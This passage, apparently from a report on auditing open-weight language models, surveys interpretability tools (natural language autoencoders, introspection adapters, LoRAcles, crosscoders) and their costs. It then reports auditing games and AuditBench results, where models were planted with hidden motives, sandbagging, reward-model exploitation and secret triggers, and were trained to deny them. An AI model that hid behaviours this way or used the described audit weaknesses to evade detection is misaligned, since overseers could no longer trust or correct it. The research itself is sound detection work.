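Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. They took the vector at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, from the layer on which they had trained the autoencoder.

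The verbaliser's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, with a special token marking where the vector goes. The code replaces that token's usual vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. An oracle instead adds the activation to the existing vector. The verbaliser then writes a description, which in this case included playful verse, carrots, repeated mentions of a rabbit, and possible endings that used "habit". It also included invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the original prompt. The rabbit was the useful part, because the model went on to finish the couplet with "starving rabbit".

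During training, the next step would be to score the description. Suppose the verbaliser wrote four descriptions of this activation, and the reconstructor's errors were 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.28. The average error is 0.24, so the update would make the first two descriptions more probable and the last two less probable. At the same time, the training code would adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce all four errors. It would then repeat the process with other activations.

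An auditor can also use the reconstructor to test a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and one version became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. When the team instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The experiment still gives some evidence that the model was using the information the verbaliser described, which reading the description alone couldn't establish.

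### What natural language autoencoders cost, and which models have them

For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each. That is about 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start, and several times what the activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B needed.

Running the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take around five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. The choice of layer also affects what the autoencoder detects. On one test model, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer picked up the concept behind the model's hidden motive, but one trained two thirds of the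 way through did not.

Auditors of some open-weight models can skip the training. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains a verbaliser and a reconstructor for each of four models:

| Model | Layer the autoencoder reads |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 |

The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reports that the smallest pair explains 75% of the variance on text like its training data, which was half chats and half web pages. The pair's licence allows anyone to use and modify it. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, runs the two largest pairs for the public. By default, a user can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, enough to examine a few short conversations. None of the four models is among the leading open-weight models of late 2026, so an auditor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for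 example, would have to pay to train a new pair.

### Introspection adapters

Every tool described so far requires the auditor to choose a text to run through the target, and that text may lack the hidden trigger. Two other kinds of tool start from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, which are present whatever text the auditor chooses.

An introspection adapter is a LoRA that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviours it has learned. To train one, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, first made a set of models with known behaviours from a single base model, which was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in their main experiments. They list 682 models in eight categories. Some have harmless quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools in any conversation. Others have hidden triggers, play down fire risks, or answer maths questions correctly only when given a password.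 For most categories, the researchers told the base model in a system prompt to behave in the chosen way, then fine-tuned a copy on the responses that complied.

They then trained one adapter across these models together. At each step, the code picks a few of the models, attaches the adapter and asks a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. It then adjusts the adapter to make the correct description more probable. If M is the base model, Δ the change that gave a copy its behaviour, and A the adapter, the answer comes from a model with the weights

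M + Δ + A

M and each Δ stay fixed, and only A changes. The same A has to produce a different answer for each Δ, so learning one stock reply wouldn't work.

A second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers collected the adapter's reports on models left out of the first stage, and another language model scored the reports from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the better report in each pair. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

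An auditor attaches the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and asks it questions in plain language, without collecting any vectors. Making the hundreds of models used to train the adapter is expensive, but checking another fine-tuned version takes little more than a conversation. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small adapter, applied at a single layer, has much of the effect of the full one. They think the information is already present in the model in an accessible form, and that the adapter mostly gets the model to report it.

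Shenoy and colleagues extended the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel et al., 2025), which also trained a LoRA to make a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning had changed it. They used larger models and more varied behaviours, and added the second stage.

The main bottleneck is the supply of training models. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an ordinary adapter can memorise its training set within 300 steps, after which it gets slightly worse on new models. They make additional examples by averaging the weights of two existing models:

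new weights = λ · (weights of model 1) + (1 − λ) · (weights of model 2)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be blended this way, and the blend tends to behave like something between them. Another language model merges the two descriptions into a target answer. Boëlle and colleagues can therefore enlarge the training set without fine-tuning more models, though the blends can only contain behaviours that someone has already planted.

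### LoRAcles

A LoRAcle answers questions about a change in a model's weights without running the changed model. *LoRAcles*, the paper that introduced the method, describes versions for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. The model card *LoRAcle* gives the procedure for a third version, based on Qwen3-Coder-30B.

The input is a LoRA, or another change to the weights, which would be far too large to put into a prompt as it stands. The first step is to compress it with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It splits the change to a weight matrix into simple pieces:

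ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input (v) and pushes the output in one direction (u) with strength s. The procedure keeps the 16 strongest pieces for each of seven kinds of matrix in each of 48 layers, for a total of 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 pieces. From each piece it keeps the direction that lies in the residual stream, which is v if the matrix takes its input from the stream and u if the matrix adds its output to the stream. The result is 5,376 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, in a form the base model can accept.

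The remaining steps are much like those of an activation oracle. The reader is the base model with its own LoRA added. Its prompt contains 5,376 placeholders and a question, such as what the weights contain. The code adds the vectors after the second layer with the same formula, h' = h + |h| · v/|v|, and the reader then answers the question.

The training examples are also LoRAs. The developers trained each one on a small set of web documents, so they know what it should contain. In the published *LoRAcles* training data, one LoRA was trained on a single article about living with asthma, and the reader has to summarise the article's advice from the weights alone. Other questions ask for a short phrase, a list or a yes-or-no answer. Some LoRAs were trained on up to 22 unrelated documents.

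The Qwen3-Coder version was trained on about 13,400 LoRAs, each trained for only 16 steps. The reader made one pass through the set on a single Nvidia B200 chip. ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* describes a Qwen3-14B version that was trained on 25,000 LoRAs, accepts LoRAs of different ranks and predicts the resulting behaviour in one sentence. According to *LoRAcles*, performance kept improving with up to 100,000 training LoRAs. An activation oracle can learn from ordinary text, which is plentiful, whereas every example for a LoRAcle requires training another LoRA.

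With this method, an auditor does not have to guess a trigger but does need the change in the weights. If an uploader has merged a LoRA into the model and published only the merged weights, the auditor has to subtract the original weights to recover the change. The same subtraction works for a full fine-tune, but keeping only 16 pieces per matrix then discards much of the change, which could include a hidden behaviour that took only a small edit. *LoRAcles* reports that the method can describe some behaviours learned in full fine-tunes but currently picks up only the most prominent changes.

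Researchers have also begun to train language models on raw weights, without a base model to subtract. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes one such system, Weight Oracles, which passes some of the arithmetic to ordinary code. So far it works on small transformers, the type of network that language models use, and is far from usable on a model with billions of weights.

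### What each tool needs

An auditor needs a copy of the model's weights to use any tool in this table, even if only to run the model and collect activations. "Earlier version" means the model that was fine-tuned to produce the target.

| Tool | What it works from | Earlier version needed? | Training for each base model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Activations | No | None | Scores for tokens |
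| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | One network per layer, then labelling | Features |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Only to compare two versions | 10 H100-hours (8B model) to 90 H200-hours (70B model) | Prose |
| Predictive concept decoder | Activations and a question | No | An encoder and a decoder, on 72 million tokens and then on questions | Features and prose |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | No | Two language models; about 576 H100-hours for a 27B model, after the warm start | Prose |
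| Introspection adapter | The target's weights, with a LoRA attached, and a question | Yes, to train the adapter | Hundreds of fine-tuned models, then one LoRA | Prose |
| LoRAcle | The change in the weights and a question | Yes | Thousands of LoRAs, then one more to read them | Prose |

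## Whether one tool can serve many different models

Apart from the logit lens, which returns only tokens, every tool described so far needs training for each new base model. Researchers have tried two ways to make a more informative tool that several models can share. One is to train a single reader and convert each model's activations into a form it can use. The other is to build one dictionary of features that covers two or more models. Both have to deal with the problem that different models' activations don't correspond directly.

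### Why activations don't line up

The most obvious obstacle is that models differ in width. At each token, the residual stream of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a vector of 2,880 numbers, while that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, has 4,096, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) gets around this problem by comparing how each feature relates to the roughly 42,000 vocabulary tokens that both models share.

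Another obstacle is that models have different numbers of layers, and there is no rule for matching a layer in one model to a layer in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a layer from around the middle of each model, pairing layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model.

Tokenisers also differ. One model may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9", so the first has one vector for that text and the second has two. Jiralerspong and Bricken's code extends the shorter piece of text until the two match, then takes the vector at the last token of each piece. This worked on more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts, and most of the failures were chats with emoji, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters. Comparing many models by their shared tokens is harder. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated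 Token* (2026), adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary cut the number of strings shared by all the models from 3,471 to 152.

Even two models with the same width and tokeniser would learn different directions for the same idea. Suppose each represented a text with only two numbers. Model A might represent "French" as (1, 0) and "angry" as (0, 1), while model B used (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). An angry French text would then be (1, 1) in A and (−0.2, 1.4) in B. Here, a rotation converts one into the other exactly. With real models, someone has to learn the conversion from texts that both have processed, and there may be no exact conversion.

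Converted vectors can also closely resemble the target model's own and still fail when the model uses them. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map to convert activation vectors from a small Pythia model into those of a larger one with the same tokeniser. The converted vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the larger model's own, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). But when they replaced the larger model's vectors with the converted ones, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the vectors' length raised this only to 0.8%. Putting the larger model's own vectors back through the same code did not reduce its accuracy, so the code did not cause the drop.

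This evidence is narrow because the models were tiny and bad at the task to begin with. An audit tool also has an easier job, since it only has to read a translated vector, not compute with it. Still, a close fit does not by itself show that a translation has kept the information an auditor needs.

### One reader for several models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* is the most direct attempt at a shared reader. Its adapter turns one activation from the target model into a short sequence of vectors, called soft tokens, which go into the reader's prompt where word vectors would normally be. The reader receives these and a question, but not the original text.

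Training has two stages. In the first, the reader stays frozen while the adapter learns, from about 469,000 texts, to produce soft tokens from which the reader can reproduce the text up to that point. In the second, the adapter and a LoRA on the reader are trained together using about 951,000 questions and answers on topics such as a person's profession or the main subject of a passage. No text is longer than 64 tokens.

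Each layer of each target model needs its own adapter. The default adapter has 241 million parameters, about 6% as many as the main reader, Qwen3-4B. The researchers also tried adapter-only transfer, which reduces training by keeping the LoRA trained with one target and training only a new adapter for the next. This is the closest to what a regulator would want, because everything after the adapter is identical for every model.

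The main metric was BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. A perfect match scores 1. Older methods that need no training scored below zero.

| Target model | Reader | Trained for this target | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.346 |
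| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own activation oracle | Whole oracle | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | Its own activation oracle | Whole oracle | 0.234 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.377 |

Accuracy therefore drops surprisingly little when one model reads another's activations. The drop is most consistent on specific facts, where a model nearly always reads its own activations more accurately than Qwen does. The comparison with activation oracles may slightly favor the verbalizer, since its training questions came from the same sources as the test questions.

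Using a smaller reader also saves computing time. Training Gemma-3-12B to read its own activations took 33.6 GPU-hours for one pass through both stages, while training the 4B reader to read them took 14.3. Loss on held-out data was only slightly higher with the 4B reader, at 1.66 compared with 1.60. The saving comes from running the target model once, storing its activations and then training the reader without it.

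However, the answers are poor, especially on detail. Two language models judged samples of 50 answers for each type of question. On questions of fact, 64–70% of answers were at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% were at least partly right about the details. When the question was what a text was about, only 4–6% were even partly right about the details. In one example, Syria had withdrawn its security forces from parts of Lebanon, but the verbalizer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp. The scores for factual questions match those for Qwen reading itself, so translation between models probably doesn't cause the missing detail.

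Some of the score doesn't come from the activations. The reader with the trained LoRA still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions when given no activation, apparently because it had learned what answers to such questions look like. It did far worse on specific facts, which it can't guess.

Another experiment is more worrying for auditors because the verbalizer's skill didn't carry over well to a new type of question, even about the same kind of short text. After training on classification and summaries, it scored only 0.143 on factual questions, compared with 0.366 after training on factual questions as well. Nobody has tested it on hidden behaviour, which is much further from its training tasks. The paper shows that one verbalizer can recover some of the content of short passages from four model families.

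### One dictionary for two models

Crosscoders compare models feature by feature, without a reader. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already looked for concepts common to several vision models. Researchers had also used crosscoders on language models, but only to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to use them to compare language models with different architectures.

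A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder with an encoder and a decoder for each of two models. Both models process the same text. The crosscoder averages the scores that the two encoders give each feature, keeps the highest averages (about 200 per token) and rebuilds each model's vector with that model's decoder. Each feature has one score but a separate direction in each model, and the two models' vectors can have different widths.

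The ordinary version tends to miss differences, because training favours features that help rebuild both vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, they reserved 5% for each model and left 90% shared. Training then minimises

loss = |a − (shared + A-only)|² + |b − (shared + B-only)|²

where a and b are the two models' vectors, and each bracket is what the decoder rebuilds from those features. (A small extra term revives features that have stopped being active.) An A-only feature gets no credit for helping to rebuild b, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

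They trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats, and compared two pairs of models.

- **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.** Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending abroad. Llama's part contained one for American exceptionalism.
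- **gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.** The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment feature too. Gpt-oss-20b had one for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

The researchers added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model ran to check that the features affected behaviour. Qwen normally declined to discuss what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. It described the protests and the crackdown when the researchers subtracted the CCP feature, and defended the government when they added it. Across 30 prompts, changing the CCP feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama, while the reverse was true of the American exceptionalism feature. Strengthening the copyright feature made gpt-oss-20b refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly made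 up the text it was supposed to copy.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that crosscoders can reveal something new, because the researchers didn't know about it in advance. Earlier work had led them to expect political features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found these features among many others. Of about 6,550 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and had accurate labels, and the same was true of 4,133 of the features reserved for Llama. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 251 of these Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features for closer review. Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sex, hacking and other general safety topics, and similar features often appeared in both sets, although each set was supposed to be exclusive to one model. The researchers suspect that many are false positives and recommend the method only for screening.

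The results also change from one training run to the next. The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times with 5% of features reserved for each model, once with 1% and once with 3%.

| Feature | Found in the three 5% runs | Found in the 1% and 3% runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
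| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Covid-19 origins (Qwen) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

An auditor who trained only one crosscoder could easily miss the narrower features, so it would be sensible to train several for each pair of models. A standard crosscoder also found the broad CCP feature, but the feature ranked 1,898th by exclusivity, so low that an auditor might never have reached it.

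An "exclusive" feature is a direction in one model that has no simple counterpart in the other. The other model may still have the concept, and Llama can certainly write about Chinese government policy. The method identifies differences from whichever model the auditor picks for comparison, so a behaviour that both models have may end up among the shared features. An auditor who trains a crosscoder on two Chinese models could therefore miss censorship entirely.

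*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one dictionary that can cover more than two models, with a correction for their widths. Other architectures may be harder to handle. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but its features did not fall into clear shared and exclusive groups. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. However, the divided dictionary did find distinctive features in gpt-oss-20b, which is also a mixture of experts.

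### Shared software and computers

Auditors can already share much of the infrastructure around these tools. Neuronpedia hosts features, labels and other data for about forty models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and anyone can search them in a browser. In October 2026 it listed many models from Google and Alibaba but none from Moonshot AI or Z.ai, whose models are among the strongest open-weight ones.

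*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announces the release of the software that runs Neuronpedia's tools. The software gives researchers 34 standard points at which to read or change a model's activations, with the same names in every supported architecture. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes text more than 40 times as fast as a widely used alternative. Lin checked its output against other software on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other programs. A faulty reading may therefore come from the software that extracts the activations, before anyone interprets them.

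Many auditors also lack the hardware to run a large model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to share that hardware. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free software library, and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on them. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, but only for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. A European regulator could use NNsight but would have to find its own computers.

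All this makes activations easier to access but doesn't explain what they mean. For example, Neuronpedia reports that circuit-tracer, Anthropic's open-source library for mapping the steps behind a model's answer, now works with any model in a common format, but the user must first create a component for that model.

### What a year of releases would cost

The published costs are for fairly small target models, with at most 34 billion parameters in the verbalizer experiments and 20 billion in the crosscoder experiments. The yearly totals and the figures below for a trillion parameters are extrapolations.

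Suppose a regulator wants to cover 30 major releases a year, and a high-end chip costs $3 an hour. Ten of the releases have nearly a trillion parameters, and the rest are about as large as the models on which researchers measured each cost.

A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model would take at least 13 chips, or in practice two machines with eight each. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100s for about a day to collect activations and one H100 for another day to train each crosscoder, a total of about 96 chip-hours. If 16 chips could collect the same amount of data from the trillion-parameter model in a day, collection would take 384 chip-hours. Training might take four times as long, or 96 chip-hours instead of 24, because the vectors would be about twice as wide and the dictionary would grow with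 them. The total would then be about 480 chip-hours.

The verbalizer estimate covers three layers and one pass through the data, plus about 115 chip-hours to collect activations from each giant model. An activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder needs copies of the target model, so the compute it requires should grow with the target's size. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the compute for an activation oracle rose almost in proportion to size, and the table's figures for both tools are based on the assumption that this trend continues.

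| Tool | Measured chip-hours per model | One trillion-parameter model | 30 releases | Yearly chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared verbalizer, three layers | 43 | 160 | 2,500 | $7,000 |
| Crosscoder, one run | 96 | 480 | 6,700 | $20,000 |
| Activation oracle | 90 | 1,300 | 15,000 | $44,000 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 576 | 21,000 | 225,000 | $670,000 |

The last two rows could be much too high for mixtures of experts, which do far less arithmetic per token than their size suggests. But the estimates leave out failed runs and the work of getting new software to run on a new architecture, both of which would raise them.

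For crosscoders, labelling and checking features would cost more than the chips. Each of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for this work. At an assumed two cents a query, that is $10,000 per release and $300,000 a year, 15 times the cost of the chips, though a cheaper labelling model would reduce it. Five specialists at $200,000 each would cost more than any row of the table. They would spend most of their time checking the tool's accuracy on each new model, which would be necessary even with a shared reader.

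A regulator could therefore afford to apply at least the cheaper tools to every major release, but it is less clear whether the readings would be useful.

### Which kinds of universal tool exist

Some methods work on many different models if they are retrained for each one. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders for dozens of models. Natural language autoencoders have worked on four open-weight models and on the three Claude models that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists. Their reconstruction scores allow a rough comparison between models.

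A shared reader with a small adapter trained for each model has been built only to recover the content of short texts. To find out whether one could serve auditors, researchers could plant the same set of hidden behaviours in models from several families and leave one family out when training the reader. They would then freeze the reader and train an adapter for the missing family on ordinary text, using a clean copy of the model. Finally, they would test the reader on copies with and without planted behaviours. If it found nearly as many of the behaviours as an activation oracle built for that family, with no more false alarms, regulators would have good reason to invest in a shared reader. The test should also compare the reader with prompting alone, and include a control in which the reader gets activations from the wrong model, to measure how often it is right by chance.

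No tool yet gives detailed readings of a new model on the day of release without additional training. A fair test would be to freeze the entire tool before a developer releases a model with a new architecture, then run the tool on that model.

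## How well the tools find behaviours planted for testing

Researchers usually score an audit tool by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it.

### Games with human auditors

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and other teams investigate it blind. *AuditBench* describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

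That objective was to exploit a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version of the same model, its makers trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes and answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

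According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at auditing this model depended on access to its training data. Auditors of a typical open-weight release don't have that access, so they would probably succeed less often than three times out of four.

Auditors did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's game, which Taylor and colleagues published the same year. A red team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of ability, and a blue team tried to pick them out. The blue team's ten methods included prompting, reading activations and extra training to bring out the hidden ability. Shenoy and colleagues report that none reliably identified the sandbagging models. A sandbagging model looks much like a less capable one, so its answers may give an auditor nothing unusual to investigate.

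Games with human auditors are hard to rerun with one tool added or removed, because nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with a language model agent, which can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. Its 56 target models cover 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. All the main targets are versions of Llama-3.3-70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

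The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned one set of models, the transcript-trained models, on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set, the document-trained models, on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a model on answers with the confession removed. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised the original confessions, and worked better. According to the summary published with *AuditBench*, document-trained models in the first release confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after KTO. For transcript-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. Each behaviour has four versions,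 one for each combination of planting method and suppression method.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses. The scoring is generous, since a run counts as a success if another language model judges that even one guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

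The current scores replace an earlier set. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so some models learned to write the user's next message after their own. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The baseline was about 37% before the correction, and some later papers still compare their tools with the older scores.

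### What prompting found

| Extra tool | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text without the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

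On their own, these methods did no better than ordinary chat. The scaffolding added 17 to 23 points without any more access to the target. Most of that gain came from document-trained models, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. It makes sense that a model trained on documents would reveal the planted behaviour when asked to continue one. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

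Petri is an automated tester that turns short instructions into long conversations with the target. Its transcripts helped the agent find the model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone), but the agent found the model preoccupied with animal welfare less often with them (37 runs, compared with 60). Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for sabotage, which most of these models were not trained to do.

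All three scaffolded methods count as black-box tests, but they require control over the chat format, which the developer of a closed model can withhold. Open weights therefore help auditors use these methods, even if they don't examine the model's activations.

### Where internal tools helped

AuditBench's five internal tools are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two steering methods. Each steering method adds a direction to the target model's activations while it answers. One direction is meant to make the model more honest, and the other imitates the effect of a prefilled confession.

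| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | KTO | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | Stayed at about 34% |
| Transcripts | KTO | Fell by 3.8 points |

Honesty steering performed very badly and pulls down the averages. It cut success to 22.3% across all the models, and on document-trained models with SFT it did 11 points worse than chat alone. The other four tools average about 51% on those models, which is a useful improvement on the 40.2% for chat alone but still far below the 86.6% for scaffolded text completion.

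Activation oracles and prefill-based steering did best of the five, each beating the baseline on 8 of the 14 behaviours in that easiest group. The clearest success was with a model that argues against AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoders, which showed features for AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. However, the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, and the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the scaffolded prompting tools.

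No internal tool helped the agent find the planted behaviour in the model that praises Anthropic's staff. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both after SFT. When the target had to write a user's message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this and compared how the target treated people from different companies.

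In *AuditBench*, internal tools mostly did no better than prompting. This surprised one commenter, because the researchers had trained the target models to resist prompting but had done nothing to hide the planted behaviour from tools that read activations.

But the set-up also put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The agent received fixed readings from 50 generic prompts and couldn't choose what the sparse autoencoder, logit lens or oracle examined. A tendency to praise Anthropic's staff, for example, may leave little trace in activations from prompts that never mention Anthropic. The oracle had answered the same standard question five times at each token, so the agent couldn't ask specific questions and follow up, which is the main reason to use an oracle. The scaffolded prompting tools, by contrast, accepted a hint from the agent and generated new inputs to fit it. AuditBench therefore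 gives good evidence about this inexpensive way of using an oracle, but weaker evidence about oracles in general.

### Why good evidence did not always lead to the right answer

The researchers also tested each tool without the agent. They either gave the tool's output directly to a language model and asked what behaviour the output suggested, or checked how much of the output was strong evidence for the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests still did not help the agent, and *AuditBench* gives three reasons.

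One problem is that the agent often left a good tool unused. It never called plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In only about 15% of runs, it found the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brings out.

Some tools also produced misleading output. Targets under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents that read the summaries asked about ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

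The agent also had trouble getting from a clue to a hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features closely related to this behaviour, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It had the same trouble with ordinary transcripts. Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing more excitable as a conversation went on, but the agent attributed this to sycophancy.

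Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator would probably make fewer of these mistakes. It would also write better prompts, so internal tools may not gain more than prompting would.

### Secrets and hidden motives

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on three kinds of secret that other researchers had planted. Twenty versions of Gemma play the secret-word game, each with its own word. Others assume that the user is a man, or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. In each case, Karvonen's team took activations from a prompt that didn't contain the secret and asked the oracle one direct question.

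The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the coded instructions it scored 59%, against 52%. The best prompting method had the target finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat that method on two of the three tasks.

The secret word never appears in the text, so the oracle can't have found it by reconstructing the passage. That makes the 21% better evidence of information from inside the model than a higher score on a reading task would be. But the oracle still missed the word about four times in five, and the researchers knew there was a secret word to ask about. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a partial remedy of accepting a word only when enough of ten answers agree on it, which gives fewer answers but makes a larger share of them right.

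The advantage is less clear when the text does contain clues. On one task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match a black-box baseline, and outperformed it with 50. Oracles trained for narrow tasks often matched linear probes, which are far simpler classifiers, but never clearly beat them.

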